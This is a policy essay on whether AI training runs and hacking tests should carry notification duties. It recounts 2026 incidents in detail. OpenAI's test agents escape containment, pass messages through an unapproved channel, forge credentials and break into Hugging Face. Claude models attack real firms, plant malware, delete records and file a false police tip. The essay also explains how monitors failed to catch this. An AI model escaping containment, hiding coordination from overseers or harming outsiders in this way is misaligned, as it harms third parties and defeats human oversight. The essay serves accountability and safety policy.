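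Belfield expects the burden of reporting to be small, because a company cannot plan an expensive run without already knowing most of what it would have to report. That seems right for dates, computation and location, but less convincing for expected abilities, which he admits can surprise even the developer. A company might also write a vague forecast to avoid being wrong in public.

He would give full security details only to trusted bodies such as home governments, and tell the public only whether the company considers its security adequate. For most of the commercially sensitive items, he lists the costs and benefits of publication and concludes that someone must weigh them. This leaves open the hardest question, which is how much to tell people outside government. A government warned in confidence can prepare for a powerful hacking model, but a hospital needs some of the same warning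 to update its computers in time.

The laws passed so far require developers to report few of the eight listed items before training. Europe requires notice of only one, the expected amount of computation. The American order, since revoked, covered more items, including security measures and the location of the computers, and required developers to report them all to one department.

### What neighbours of a data centre learn

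People who live next to a data centre may receive detailed notice about the building. In much of the United States, a developer who needs land rezoned or a special permit must go through a public hearing, and local officials write to nearby owners beforehand. Residents can ask about power lines, cooling water and the noise of fans and backup generators. Chandler, Arizona, also requires a noise study. Where zoning already permits data centres, though, a developer may not need a hearing. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centres, ended that automatic permission in March 2025.

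Even information about electricity and water can be hard to get. In 2021 the city of The Dalles, Oregon, sued a newspaper to keep Google's water use secret, arguing that the figures were a trade secret. It dropped the case the following year, and the figures showed that Google's data centres were using more than a quarter of the city's water. In Memphis, Tennessee, Elon Musk's company xAI ran gas turbines at its data centre for about a year before the county health department issued a permit for 15 of them in July 2025. Residents had a public hearing in April 2025, when the turbines were already running. Europe is somewhat more systematic. Since 2024 it has required operators of all but the smallest data centres to report their energy and water use each year.

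None of these notices covers the training. An air permit lists turbines and the pollution they may emit, and a zoning application describes a building. In neither does a company have to disclose whether the computers inside are training a frontier model, testing its ability to hack or answering customers' questions. Belfield suggested in 2025 that a site using a gigawatt of power would make economic sense only for a frontier training run, so people could guess from a site's size that it was being used for one. That guess is less reliable now that companies also need enormous sites to run models for their customers, and people still couldn't learn from it when a run began or what the model might be able to do.

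A town council that did find out would have few options. California's SB 53 cancels any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state. A council in either state can still object to a building's noise, but it cannot write its own safety rules for the work inside, as Cambridge did in 1977.

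## AI tests that reached outside systems, 2026

In 2026, AI models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers, and some of the owners did not notice. The owners had not agreed to take part in a test, and nobody had told them that one was running. METR had warned of such harm in January 2025, when it could not cite an actual case.

### OpenAI's models inside Hugging Face

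Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. The models that broke into it were attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems. OpenAI ran them as *agents*, which work through long tasks on their own by writing commands and reading the results. The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could install software through a server inside OpenAI. They exploited flaws in that server to reach the internet, where they searched for the test's answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company never planned to release. Of the problems the agents discussed with one another, 93% were ones that no OpenAI model had solved.

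The first signs had appeared two months earlier, while OpenAI was training new models. OpenAI's August technical report describes a note that an agent left on the server on 12 May, asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and began to use the server as a message board, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both problems around that time, but the leaders who handled later alarms did not know about the message board or understand what it meant.

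On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, and those on call advised that the run need not be stopped. On 4 July the agents overloaded and disabled the server. OpenAI rebuilt it, reported a flaw to the software's maker on 6 July and restarted its hacking tests the next day.

The agents were back on the internet by 8 July. Two days later they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of the company's servers, downloaded four private collections of code and took some internal data.

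Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. It published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, after reporting the attack to law enforcement. At that point it knew that AI agents had attacked it, but not whose agents they were. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July an alert about OpenAI's internal network led the company to investigate the agents' activity. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials it had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. As Willison notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, this was how OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same attack. The technical report gives 20 July as the date OpenAI notified Hugging Face. The public announcement followed on 21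 July.

OpenAI detected the attack eight days after 11 July, told Hugging Face after nine days and told the public after ten. But one of its teams had seen agents on the internet about 55 days before anyone warned Hugging Face. On 26 May, agents had also used leaked credentials to create material on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI found no link between that incident and the July attack, and described it three months after it happened, in the technical report.

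In June OpenAI could hardly have known whom to warn, because the agents had not yet chosen their July target. Stopping the tests would have protected outsiders much better than a notice. But by 10 July the agents were sharing Hugging Face credentials on the message board, and a warning that day could have reached Hugging Face before the break-in.

Notice would also have made the clean-up easier. Hugging Face had to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack code, so it had to use a freely downloadable model instead. OpenAI had removed such restrictions from the models that attacked Hugging Face.

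### The break-ins that Anthropic found afterwards

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which its model, Claude, could have reached the internet. The company began the review on 23 July and stopped all hacking tests that day. By 24 July it had found three cases in which Claude had entered a real organisation's systems, the earliest in April. Anthropic sent notices on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. It could reach only two of the organisations at first, and neither had detected anything.

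Each test asked Claude to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that supplied the tests. In four runs Claude attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional one, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In another run it put a malicious program in a public software library. The program stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real computers, one of which belonged to a security company. In the last case, Claude scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the company was real.

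These six runs were about one in 23,500 of those reviewed. A failure that rare would be easy to miss by checking only a sample, but a company that runs more than 100,000 tests should expect to see it.

The July review also missed a case. In August, while collecting records for METR to examine, Anthropic found another set of tests that had been connected to the internet. They included a January 2026 break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic published these results on 9 September, after notifying everyone affected.

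Anthropic also changed its explanation in the September report. In July it had described the cases as closer to operational failures than to faults in the model, because Claude had written that it took the real systems for part of a simulation. After further experiments, the company concluded that Claude had read the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had been reckless. Anthropic regretted making such strong claims in July about what the model believed. It also disclosed that Claude had deleted records at the company with the shared name, which the July account had not mentioned.

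### A false tip and a British test

On the night of 18 July, a Claude model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description. WADK's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reported that the police system flagged the message as spam, so homicide investigators never received it.

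Anthropic asked Claude to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. Because this was not a test of Claude's ability to hack, a notification rule limited to dangerous-capability tests would not have covered it.

Anthropic found the false tip on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and disclosed the incident publicly two days later. The police department called "the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The delay totalled 81 days, 72 of them before Anthropic found the tip.

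The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had also used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and had bypassed restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal, notified each agency and briefed the White House. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reported that the White House then directed AI companies to secure their systems.

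The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, also had an accident in late July, when agents in a hacking challenge took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. This happened in ten of 122 runs (8%). According to Willison (2026), who quotes the institute's technical paper, the attempts failed and caused no known harm.

The institute had deliberately connected the agents to the internet. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the institute had also disabled some of the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and had not told the agents what they must not do online. Outsiders therefore had little protection except the agents' own restraint. The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and contained the incident within about an hour. Willison quoted the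 institute's report on 5 August, so it was public within 11 days of the first actions.

### How long people waited

Anthropic gave only the month for some of its cases, so their delays appear as ranges.

| Case | Days until the tester noticed | Days until those affected heard | Days until the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, 11 July | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Anthropic, April | 85 to 114 | 88 to 117 | 91 to 120 |
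| Anthropic, January | At least 182 | At most 251 | 221 to 251 |
| False police tip, 18 July | 72 | 81 | 83 |

Most of the delay in warning the affected organisations came before the companies knew about the break-ins. After discovering a break-in, OpenAI warned Hugging Face within about a day, and Anthropic sent its July notices within three days. Hanford's managers, by contrast, knew about their radioactive releases from the start and hid them for decades. A deadline that runs from discovery, as California's does, would have done little for the organisations affected in the AI cases. Earlier warning would have required someone to read the test records while the tests ran.

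### Whether any law required these notices

Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no general duty in American law to disclose dangerous behaviour by an AI model before it causes concrete harm. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly traded in July.

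All 50 US states legally require notice when certain kinds of personal information leak. These laws mostly place the duty on the organisation that holds the data, which in this case was the victim. If Claude copied customers' details from a company, the company might have to tell them, but could not until it knew about the theft. Anthropic did not name the companies, so customers cannot use its reports to find out whether the break-ins affected them.

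Only one of the three state laws on frontier models, California's SB 53, was in force. It requires developers to report four kinds of incident, and the 2026 cases clearly fall outside three of them, because nobody was injured and nobody reported damage near the law's threshold for a catastrophe.

The fourth kind is deception of the developer, which counts only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law exempts tests designed to provoke such deception, but that exemption does not cover everything that happens in a hacking test. ExploitGym was designed to bring out hacking, not deception of OpenAI, and the message board first appeared in training.

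The deception rule could plausibly apply to OpenAI, whose agents forged administrator credentials and passed messages through channels the company had not approved. A court would have to decide whether that was deception and whether it made a catastrophe materially more likely. OpenAI's description of the episode as a "warning shot" would support the second point. The argument is much weaker for Anthropic's break-ins, since the company reports that Claude never tried to hide what it had done. If the false tip deceived anyone, it was the police rather than Anthropic.

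If SB 53 did apply to OpenAI, a report was due within 15 days of discovery. The deadline would have been in early August if discovery means the July investigation, or around 10 June if it means what the team saw in late May. Such reports are confidential, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI filed one. SB 53 did not require anyone to tell Hugging Face.

A federal bill introduced on 23 July cites the Hugging Face attack but would not require reports of events during "structured testing", according to the DeepLearning.AI article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

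Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that American hacking law depends on whether someone knowingly broke in, and OpenAI may not have meant to attack anyone. WADK reported that Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, has sued OpenAI over the attack. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

### The European inquiries

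The European Commission has stronger powers. By mid-October 2026, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web.

Some lawyers argue that the research exemption in the EU's AI Act covers the companies' tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before anyone sells it or puts it into service. This exemption fits OpenAI's unreleased research model well, but fits GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, less well because OpenAI sells a version of it.

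The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, and nobody planned the agents' attacks on real companies. The Commission has a better argument in its guidelines, which treat the duty to manage a model's risks as starting with the main training run. If the exemption covered every test before release, a developer would have to control a model's risks during training but could ignore the dangers of the tests that measure those risks. Lawmakers are unlikely to have intended that, though no court has ruled on it.

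### Why the safeguards were off

Both companies defend lowering safeguards during such tests. OpenAI (2026) switched off the programs that normally block high-risk hacking requests so that it could estimate the most its models could do. Anthropic gives the same reason but adds that the practice is safe only if the test is properly contained. Developers need to know a model's full abilities before they can decide how to protect the released version.

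This justifies letting a model attack a practice target, but it does not explain why nobody was watching closely. OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It later calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic likewise acknowledged that it would have found the problem sooner if it had checked its internet connections beforehand and monitored the tests in real time. Neither precaution would have made a model look less capable than it was.

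Even good monitoring cannot replace containment, because a physical or digital barrier does not depend on the model's account of its actions. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reviews records after the event, would have missed the booby-trapped program because Claude's reasoning led it to classify the setting as a simulation.

After the attack, OpenAI paused some training, restricted internet access and required monitoring for training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Anthropic ended the process that had produced the false tip and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

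### What voluntary disclosure leaves out

Critics object that the public hears only about the failures companies choose to report. Hutchins called OpenAI's July notice "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and for $100 million worth of computing power to build defences. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that other AI executives also wanted details, but OpenAI would not give a date for its report. It published the report on 26 August, 36 days after the first announcement.

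OpenAI also had less choice about disclosure than its announcement might suggest. Hugging Face had already made the attack public, called in outside investigators and found OpenAI's server name in its own records, so it might well have identified OpenAI without help.

Anthropic's July disclosure is better evidence that a company will voluntarily report an embarrassing failure. The two affected organisations had noticed nothing, so Anthropic could probably have kept quiet. But it looked for break-ins only after OpenAI's announcement, six months after the January case. The public cannot distinguish a developer that never searches its records, and so has nothing to disclose, from one whose tests were safe. Merken and Scarcella report that outside researchers have since identified more incidents allegedly involving agents linked to OpenAI.

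Outside investigators reduce this problem. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own report on OpenAI's models the day OpenAI released its account. Anthropic agreed to give METR records from beyond the period of the break-ins and to let employees share confidential information with the organisation. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks, and extending it requires Anthropic's consent.

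## Should training runs and dangerous-capability tests carry notification duties?

Hugging Face itself caught the AI agents that broke into its systems in 2026, and other organisations learned of break-ins because Anthropic chose to search its own records. No American law clearly entitled them to a warning. Whether one should depends partly on the activity it would cover. A dangerous-capability test has a start date, a set of tasks and a hazard that the testers can name, because they are asking an existing model to hack or to help with a weapon. A frontier training run also has a start date, but the developer learns what the model can do only as training goes on, and sometimes only after it ends.

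A developer can disclose more before a dangerous-capability test than before a training run. Before a hacking test, for example, the developer can say which model will run, which safeguards are off, how the test computers connect to the internet and who can stop the test. An official who reads this can ask about a specific danger while there is still time to fix it. Before a training run, the developer can give only the planned amount of computation and a forecast of the model's abilities. Such a notice is still useful, mainly because the official learns from it which company to question later.

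But the two activities overlap. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet during training, before the July hacking tests. Developers now train models on long tasks with real software tools, so a training run can pose the same hazard as a hacking test even if no one calls it a test. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which is voluntary US guidance, covers both. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) gHale (2026) notes in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that the guidance is meant especially for unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards.

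### How far the older comparisons hold

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) groups frontier AI with civilian nuclear power, aviation and certain life sciences research as "security-critical" sectors. The worst accidents in these sectors may be similarly severe, but the harm reaches people in different ways.

| | Power reactor | Gene or pathogen laboratory | Training run | Hacking test |
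|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is exposed | People within a known distance | Neighbours, then anyone an infected worker meets | Mostly unknown until the model's abilities are clear | Owners of any computer the model can reach |
| Measuring the hazard beforehand | Mostly possible | Possible for known organisms, harder for altered ones | Difficult | Possible in part, since the model already exists |
| Containment | Steel and concrete | Sealed rooms and filtered air | Limits on network access, and security for the weights | Limits on network access |
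| Spread | Weakens with distance | Can grow with each infection | Stolen weights can be copied without limit | Can cross the world in seconds |
| Reversibility | Contamination can last for decades | An outbreak may be impossible to stop | Easy until a copy escapes | Owners can replace passwords but cannot recover secrets |
| What a warned person can do | Shelter, leave, avoid local milk | Watch for symptoms, get treatment | Very little, though governments can prepare | Check records, replace passwords, repair flaws |

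The first row counts against copying the reactor rules, since the people at risk from a hacking test need not live near the data centre. The containment row leaves out a larger difference, which is that a model trained to hack may search for weaknesses in its containment, as a virus does not. NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". The barrier is therefore least reliable when the test finds a dangerous ability, whereas building a better reactor does not weaken the walls around it.

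Recombinant DNA is a closer match in one respect, since people in 1976 were arguing about a hazard that nobody could yet measure. Seven years of experience then showed that the common experiments were safe. That evidence carried over from year to year because the laboratory bacterium changed little. Frontier models change much more, so even a hundred thousand harmless tests of last year's model are weak evidence that this year's is safe.

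AI experiments are relatively easy to reverse. A developer can stop a run and delete an unreleased model within minutes, whereas Hanford's managers could not recover the iodine they had released. Early warning is therefore more valuable for AI, provided it reaches someone who can order a stop.

### What a duty could achieve

People have a claim to be told about a risk that is imposed on them and that they cannot escape, even if they can do nothing with the information. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and its allies wrote to Senate leaders in September that "neither the public nor lawmakers have any meaningful insight" into what companies' unreleased models can do. The Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) similarly argues that the public cannot deliberate about AI policy if it has no idea what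 companies are building. It was written by a policy analyst and a former OpenAI researcher who agreed on this point despite having disagreed about the safety bill that California's governor vetoed. The public's claim is a good reason to tell people something, but a summary published a year later might satisfy it.

The case for telling outsiders sooner is that some of them can prepare. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) works through an example in which a developer discovers before release that a model is good at hacking. The developer reports this to a government coordinator, which alerts the agencies that defend critical infrastructure. The agencies and the developer can then use the model to strengthen that infrastructure before attackers have anything similar. Companies that rent out computing power could also tighten their security. Peter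 Wildeford, who co-founded an AI policy institute, argues in Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* that developers should disclose a new ability close to when they notice it, because release may be too late.

A notification duty might also make developers more careful. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, found that companies' reports on dangerous-capability tests often leave out basic details of the method. They cite earlier work on reports that gave results only for models with safeguards on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be if users got around them. A notice filed before a test would work somewhat like preregistration in science, where researchers record their plan before they see the data. A developer that had told a regulator about ten tests would find it awkward to publish only the seven most reassuring results.

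The size of this effect is uncertain. The Massachusetts water study gives some reason to expect better behaviour when bad results go directly to the people affected. But water suppliers are tested repeatedly against fixed limits, whereas AI developers choose many of their own tests, and the failures that matter most are rare.

Notices also produce evidence for later rules. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others describes an "evidence dilemma", in which officials may lock in bad policy if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait. Reports of close calls would help because harm is still uncommon. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts an event as an incident if it could have caused harm but did not.

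### Secrets, rivals and lawsuits

Developers object that notices would expose trade secrets, such as release plans and costs. The usual reply is to file such details confidentially, which works well for notices to regulators. For notices to the public, the Foundation for American Innovation piece suggests announcing only that a developer has reached a major new capability, without explaining how. A government institute could even make the announcement without naming the company. The anonymity would be weak, because only a handful of companies could be responsible, but the method would stay secret.

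A notice could also help an attacker. A list of forthcoming hacking tests would show thieves where to find a capable model with its safeguards off, and a detailed result might teach them a technique. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers remove sensitive details from public reports, share them with an independent body and publish that body's statement. O'Brien's group would give defenders as much time as possible before anything becomes public, as security researchers do with software flaws. Neither method hides the fact that something is possible. With the ferret flu experiments, that fact alone was enough to interest other scientists. It matters less for hacking than it did for flu, since rivals already assume that models will improve.

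Confidentiality also has drawbacks. When the White House kept its review framework secret, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to keep AI regulatory framework secret* compared AI to banking, where outsiders know the standards examiners apply without seeing every file. An AI regulator could likewise publish its notification form, its deadlines and the number of companies that missed them.

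Legal liability is the hardest part of the secrecy problem. A candid incident report records what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want exactly this information. Companies may respond by writing less or by deliberately not investigating. Lawmakers could promise not to punish a truthful report in itself while leaving developers liable for the harm it describes. This would protect a company that reports a harmless close call, but a company that has damaged somebody's computers would still have a reason to consult its lawyers before reporting.

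The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes the related objection that overly broad mandatory reporting could discourage companies from sharing early warnings. It argues that less serious events should be reported through voluntary channels. One supporter of a federal incident database, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, would require reports of deaths or damage to critical infrastructure but likewise keep near-miss reporting voluntary.

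OpenAI's experience is a reason not to draw the line there. The agents' message board and their first access to the internet hurt nobody, as far as OpenAI could tell, but they came weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Under a voluntary system, OpenAI would have decided whether to report these incidents, and its own leaders did not understand what they meant. A short, confidential and compulsory report of any agent that gets past a barrier would be a small burden and would cover such cases.

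### Alarm, paperwork and thresholds

Some notices would frighten people without helping them. An ordinary person who hears that a company has begun a large training run can't shelter from it or move away. The undated Nevada handbills of 1951 had this fault. Each group should instead get information it can act on. Network operators can use an urgent technical warning, and a regulator can use a plan. Most other people can use a plain account of what happened and what officials did, which helps them decide whom to vote for or which company to trust.

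A notice is also useless if nobody reads it. If Anthropic had filed a notice before every run covered by its July review, officials would have received about 23,500 notices for each run that reached a real organisation, and they could not have told in advance which runs would do so. O'Brien and colleagues warn that vague rules would lead to this kind of over-reporting, because companies report everything when they fear punishment for leaving something out. Filing a single notice for a series of similar runs avoids most of the excess. The regulator also needs qualified staff. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants Congress to give the Commerce Department's AI testing centre at least $84 million a year.

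Then there is the problem of thresholds. Suppose that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. A model that needs 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP today would need about 1.3 × 10²⁵ two years from now:

1.2 × 10²⁶ ÷ 3² ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵

It would be just as dangerous, but would have fallen far below the American threshold and would barely exceed the European one. A compute threshold also misses many tests. When the UK AI Security Institute's agents attempted unauthorised actions in July, the institute was testing other organisations' models and had not trained any itself.

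A threshold based on capability follows the danger more closely, but someone has to judge when a model crosses it. The Foundation for American Innovation piece would rely on each company's own safety plan, so a company could postpone disclosure by testing late or setting a high threshold. It seems better to use computation to decide which developers must register, and capability to decide when they must report. For hacking tests, the duty could apply whenever the tester has reduced a capable model's safeguards and given it tools, without either threshold.

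The last objection is that strict rules will drive the work abroad or, in the words of a reader commenting on Transformer's article, "underground". In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) complains that a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing, and wants one federal law to replace it. A common form would partly address that complaint, which is about conflicting duties.

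There is little direct evidence on whether companies would relocate. A notice costs very little compared with thousands of specialised chips and the power supply to run them, so a duty to notify alone gives a company little reason to move, though a power to refuse the run would give it more. Cambridge's biotechnology companies stayed under a local law stricter than anything proposed here, though the universities there gave them a reason to stay. The more serious weakness is that an American rule would not require notice of a run in China, and a model that escaped from a test there could reach American computers just as easily.

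### Who would hear under current proposals

Most proposals would send information to the government first. Americans for Responsible Innovation sets out the most detailed scheme in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). The scheme would cover developers that train models with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and spend at least $100 million a year on training. They would file confidential quarterly reports on how far AI has automated their research, including how much computing power goes to autonomous work and how often people check the results. They would also have to report major changes between filings within four business days, a deadline borrowed from the rules for publicly traded companies.

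The advocacy group focuses on AI research because progress there could speed up every other danger and move faster than the reviews meant to control it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a blueprint in which OpenAI also accepted government monitoring in this area, proposing that a federal centre measure AI systems' ability to improve themselves. Under the advocacy group's plan, the public would learn less than officials, because only the material on safety, testing and oversight would have to be summarised publicly.

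According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, though it is unclear how the arrangement works in practice.

| Proposal or practice | What triggers it | Who hears | Binding? |
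|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation for American Innovation | A developer first sees a major new capability | The public, perhaps without the developer's name | Could be either |
| O’Brien and colleagues | Someone finds a capability that could seriously endanger the public | A government coordinator, then agencies that can respond | Partly |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Each quarter, and major changes in automated AI research | Federal regulator, with limited public summaries | Yes, if enacted |
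| NIST, NSA and CISA | An agent breaks its operator's limits | Affected parties, government and the public | No |
| Developers' agreement | A vulnerability, threat or worrying capability | Other developers in the agreement | No |

Only the federal guidance explicitly makes affected outsiders a separate group to contact. It also covers the broadest range of incidents, including those that harm no one outside the company. Hoefer cites a Claude model that could not load a practice copy of a government form and so submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the real State Department website. The model had acted outside its task, though nobody had hacked it and it had not broken into anything. In October the White House's AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and put an under secretary, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a disclosure process.

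A House bill introduced on 25 June would require AI developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). A bipartisan Senate bill would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure by certain AI companies (Gold, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, 2026). After the Hugging Face attack, two House members proposed security standards for AI agents (Sabin, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*, 2026). OpenAI itself asked Congress in September for mandatory incident reporting and for tests before release (Stanciuc, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, 2026).

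Other bills go beyond notice. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes one that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Senate negotiators have discussed letting the government block unsafe models and creating a legal duty to take reasonable care (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The commerce secretary might be able to demand proof of such care, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026).

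The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, makes the most ambitious demand. It calls for a ban on developing AI that far exceeds human abilities until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and there is "strong public buy-in". The ban would require agreement before the work begins, which goes further than a duty to announce it.

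### What surveys have asked

Most well-known polls cover AI rules in general, not public notification. In spring 2025, Gallup asked more than 3,000 US adults to choose between two policies. About 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop it as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Gallup did not specify what the rules should require.

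In late 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 UK residents, and 88% thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm to the public. Few people are likely to say no to a question that already assumes a risk of serious harm, and this one was about products in use, so the result is weak evidence of what the public thinks about training.

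With its autumn 2025 survey of 2,000 US adults, the Future of Life Institute came closest to asking about consent. In that survey, 64% thought superhuman AI should either wait until it is proven safe and controllable or never be built, and only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The 64% includes both people who would accept the technology conditionally and people who would never accept it, and the condition was proof of safety rather than a vote.

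*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 166 specialists, out of 379 invited in 2024, who rated their agreement with 98 statements. Most agreed that a company whose model crosses a danger threshold should say so publicly and inform key stakeholders. They were divided about compute thresholds, but widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable. The sample came mainly from an expert network run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and the survey did not include a question on whether thresholds were a good idea.

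These results show wide support for oversight, but they don't show whether people want to get a letter, check a website or have a regulator read the notices for them. The 1986 survey on genetically engineered organisms suggests that many would choose the regulator.

### An illustration: notice for one hacking test

The illustrative design below combines parts of existing proposals. A hypothetical developer plans to give an unreleased model 900 hacking problems over three weeks, with the model's safeguards off. The model cannot browse the internet but can install software through an internal server.

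| When | What the developer or regulator does | Who hears |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days before | Developer files the dates, the model, the missing safeguards, every network connection and the names of those who can stop the test | Regulator, in confidence |
| During the test | Regulator runs a contact point, day and night, for anyone who suspects that an AI agent has entered their systems | Developers with tests under way |
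| Within 24 hours of a warning sign | Developer reports any agent that has passed a barrier or nearly done so | Regulator, in confidence |
| Within 24 hours of identifying a victim | Developer explains what the agent did and which passwords to replace | The victim |
| 60 days after the test | Developer publishes the number of runs, the failures and the repairs, without attack code | Everyone |

The regulator could ask questions but could not forbid the test. One notice would cover all 900 problems. If five developers each ran 40 such tests a year, the regulator would receive 200 notices, or about four a week, which a small office could read properly.

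NIST, NSA and CISA already advise developers to set up channels for outsiders to report incidents. A shared contact point would be an important addition, because a victim may not know whose agents are in its network. The regulator would pass reports to developers and reply to a caller only if a developer found a match, so that attackers couldn't use the contact point to find out when tests are running.

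This design might have helped in July 2026, before the break-in. OpenAI's staff traced an alert to a hacking test on 27 June, and agents disabled the internal server on 4 July. If the company had treated either event as a warning sign, the regulator would have known about it before the tests restarted on 7 July. An official could then have asked who was watching that server, and OpenAI might have responded by switching on the monitors it already had, perhaps in time to prevent the break-in.

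Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. If it had reported the attack to the contact point by then and OpenAI had checked its records within a day, the two companies would have made the connection by 17 July instead of 20 July. That would have made the clean-up easier but would not have prevented the theft, because the agents had run their last commands on 13 July. A call before then might have stopped them.

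The design would not have fixed the faulty server or alerted OpenAI to what its agents were doing inside Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Its 24-hour deadlines start only when somebody notices a problem, so lawmakers would also have to require monitoring during tests, which is a safety rule rather than a notification rule.

Some cases would also fall outside the design. The false tip came from an exercise that nobody considered dangerous. OpenAI's agents first escaped in May during training, so the 24-hour reports would have to cover training runs as well as tests. The UK institute's accident would be covered only if the rules applied to government testers.

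### What consent would require

Under this design, nobody could refuse. To get consent as well as give notice, a developer would have to wait until a person or body entitled to decide had agreed. That person or body would need the relevant facts, enough time to study them and no financial interest in the decision.

Individual consent is practical when an AI model's hacking ability is tested on real systems. Security firms already get written permission before they try to break into a client's network, and an AI developer could do the same. The system's owner could set limits, choose the date and withdraw. The owner's consent would not cover other people the model might reach if it escaped. Nobody can list those people beforehand, so only a public body could accept the risk on their behalf.

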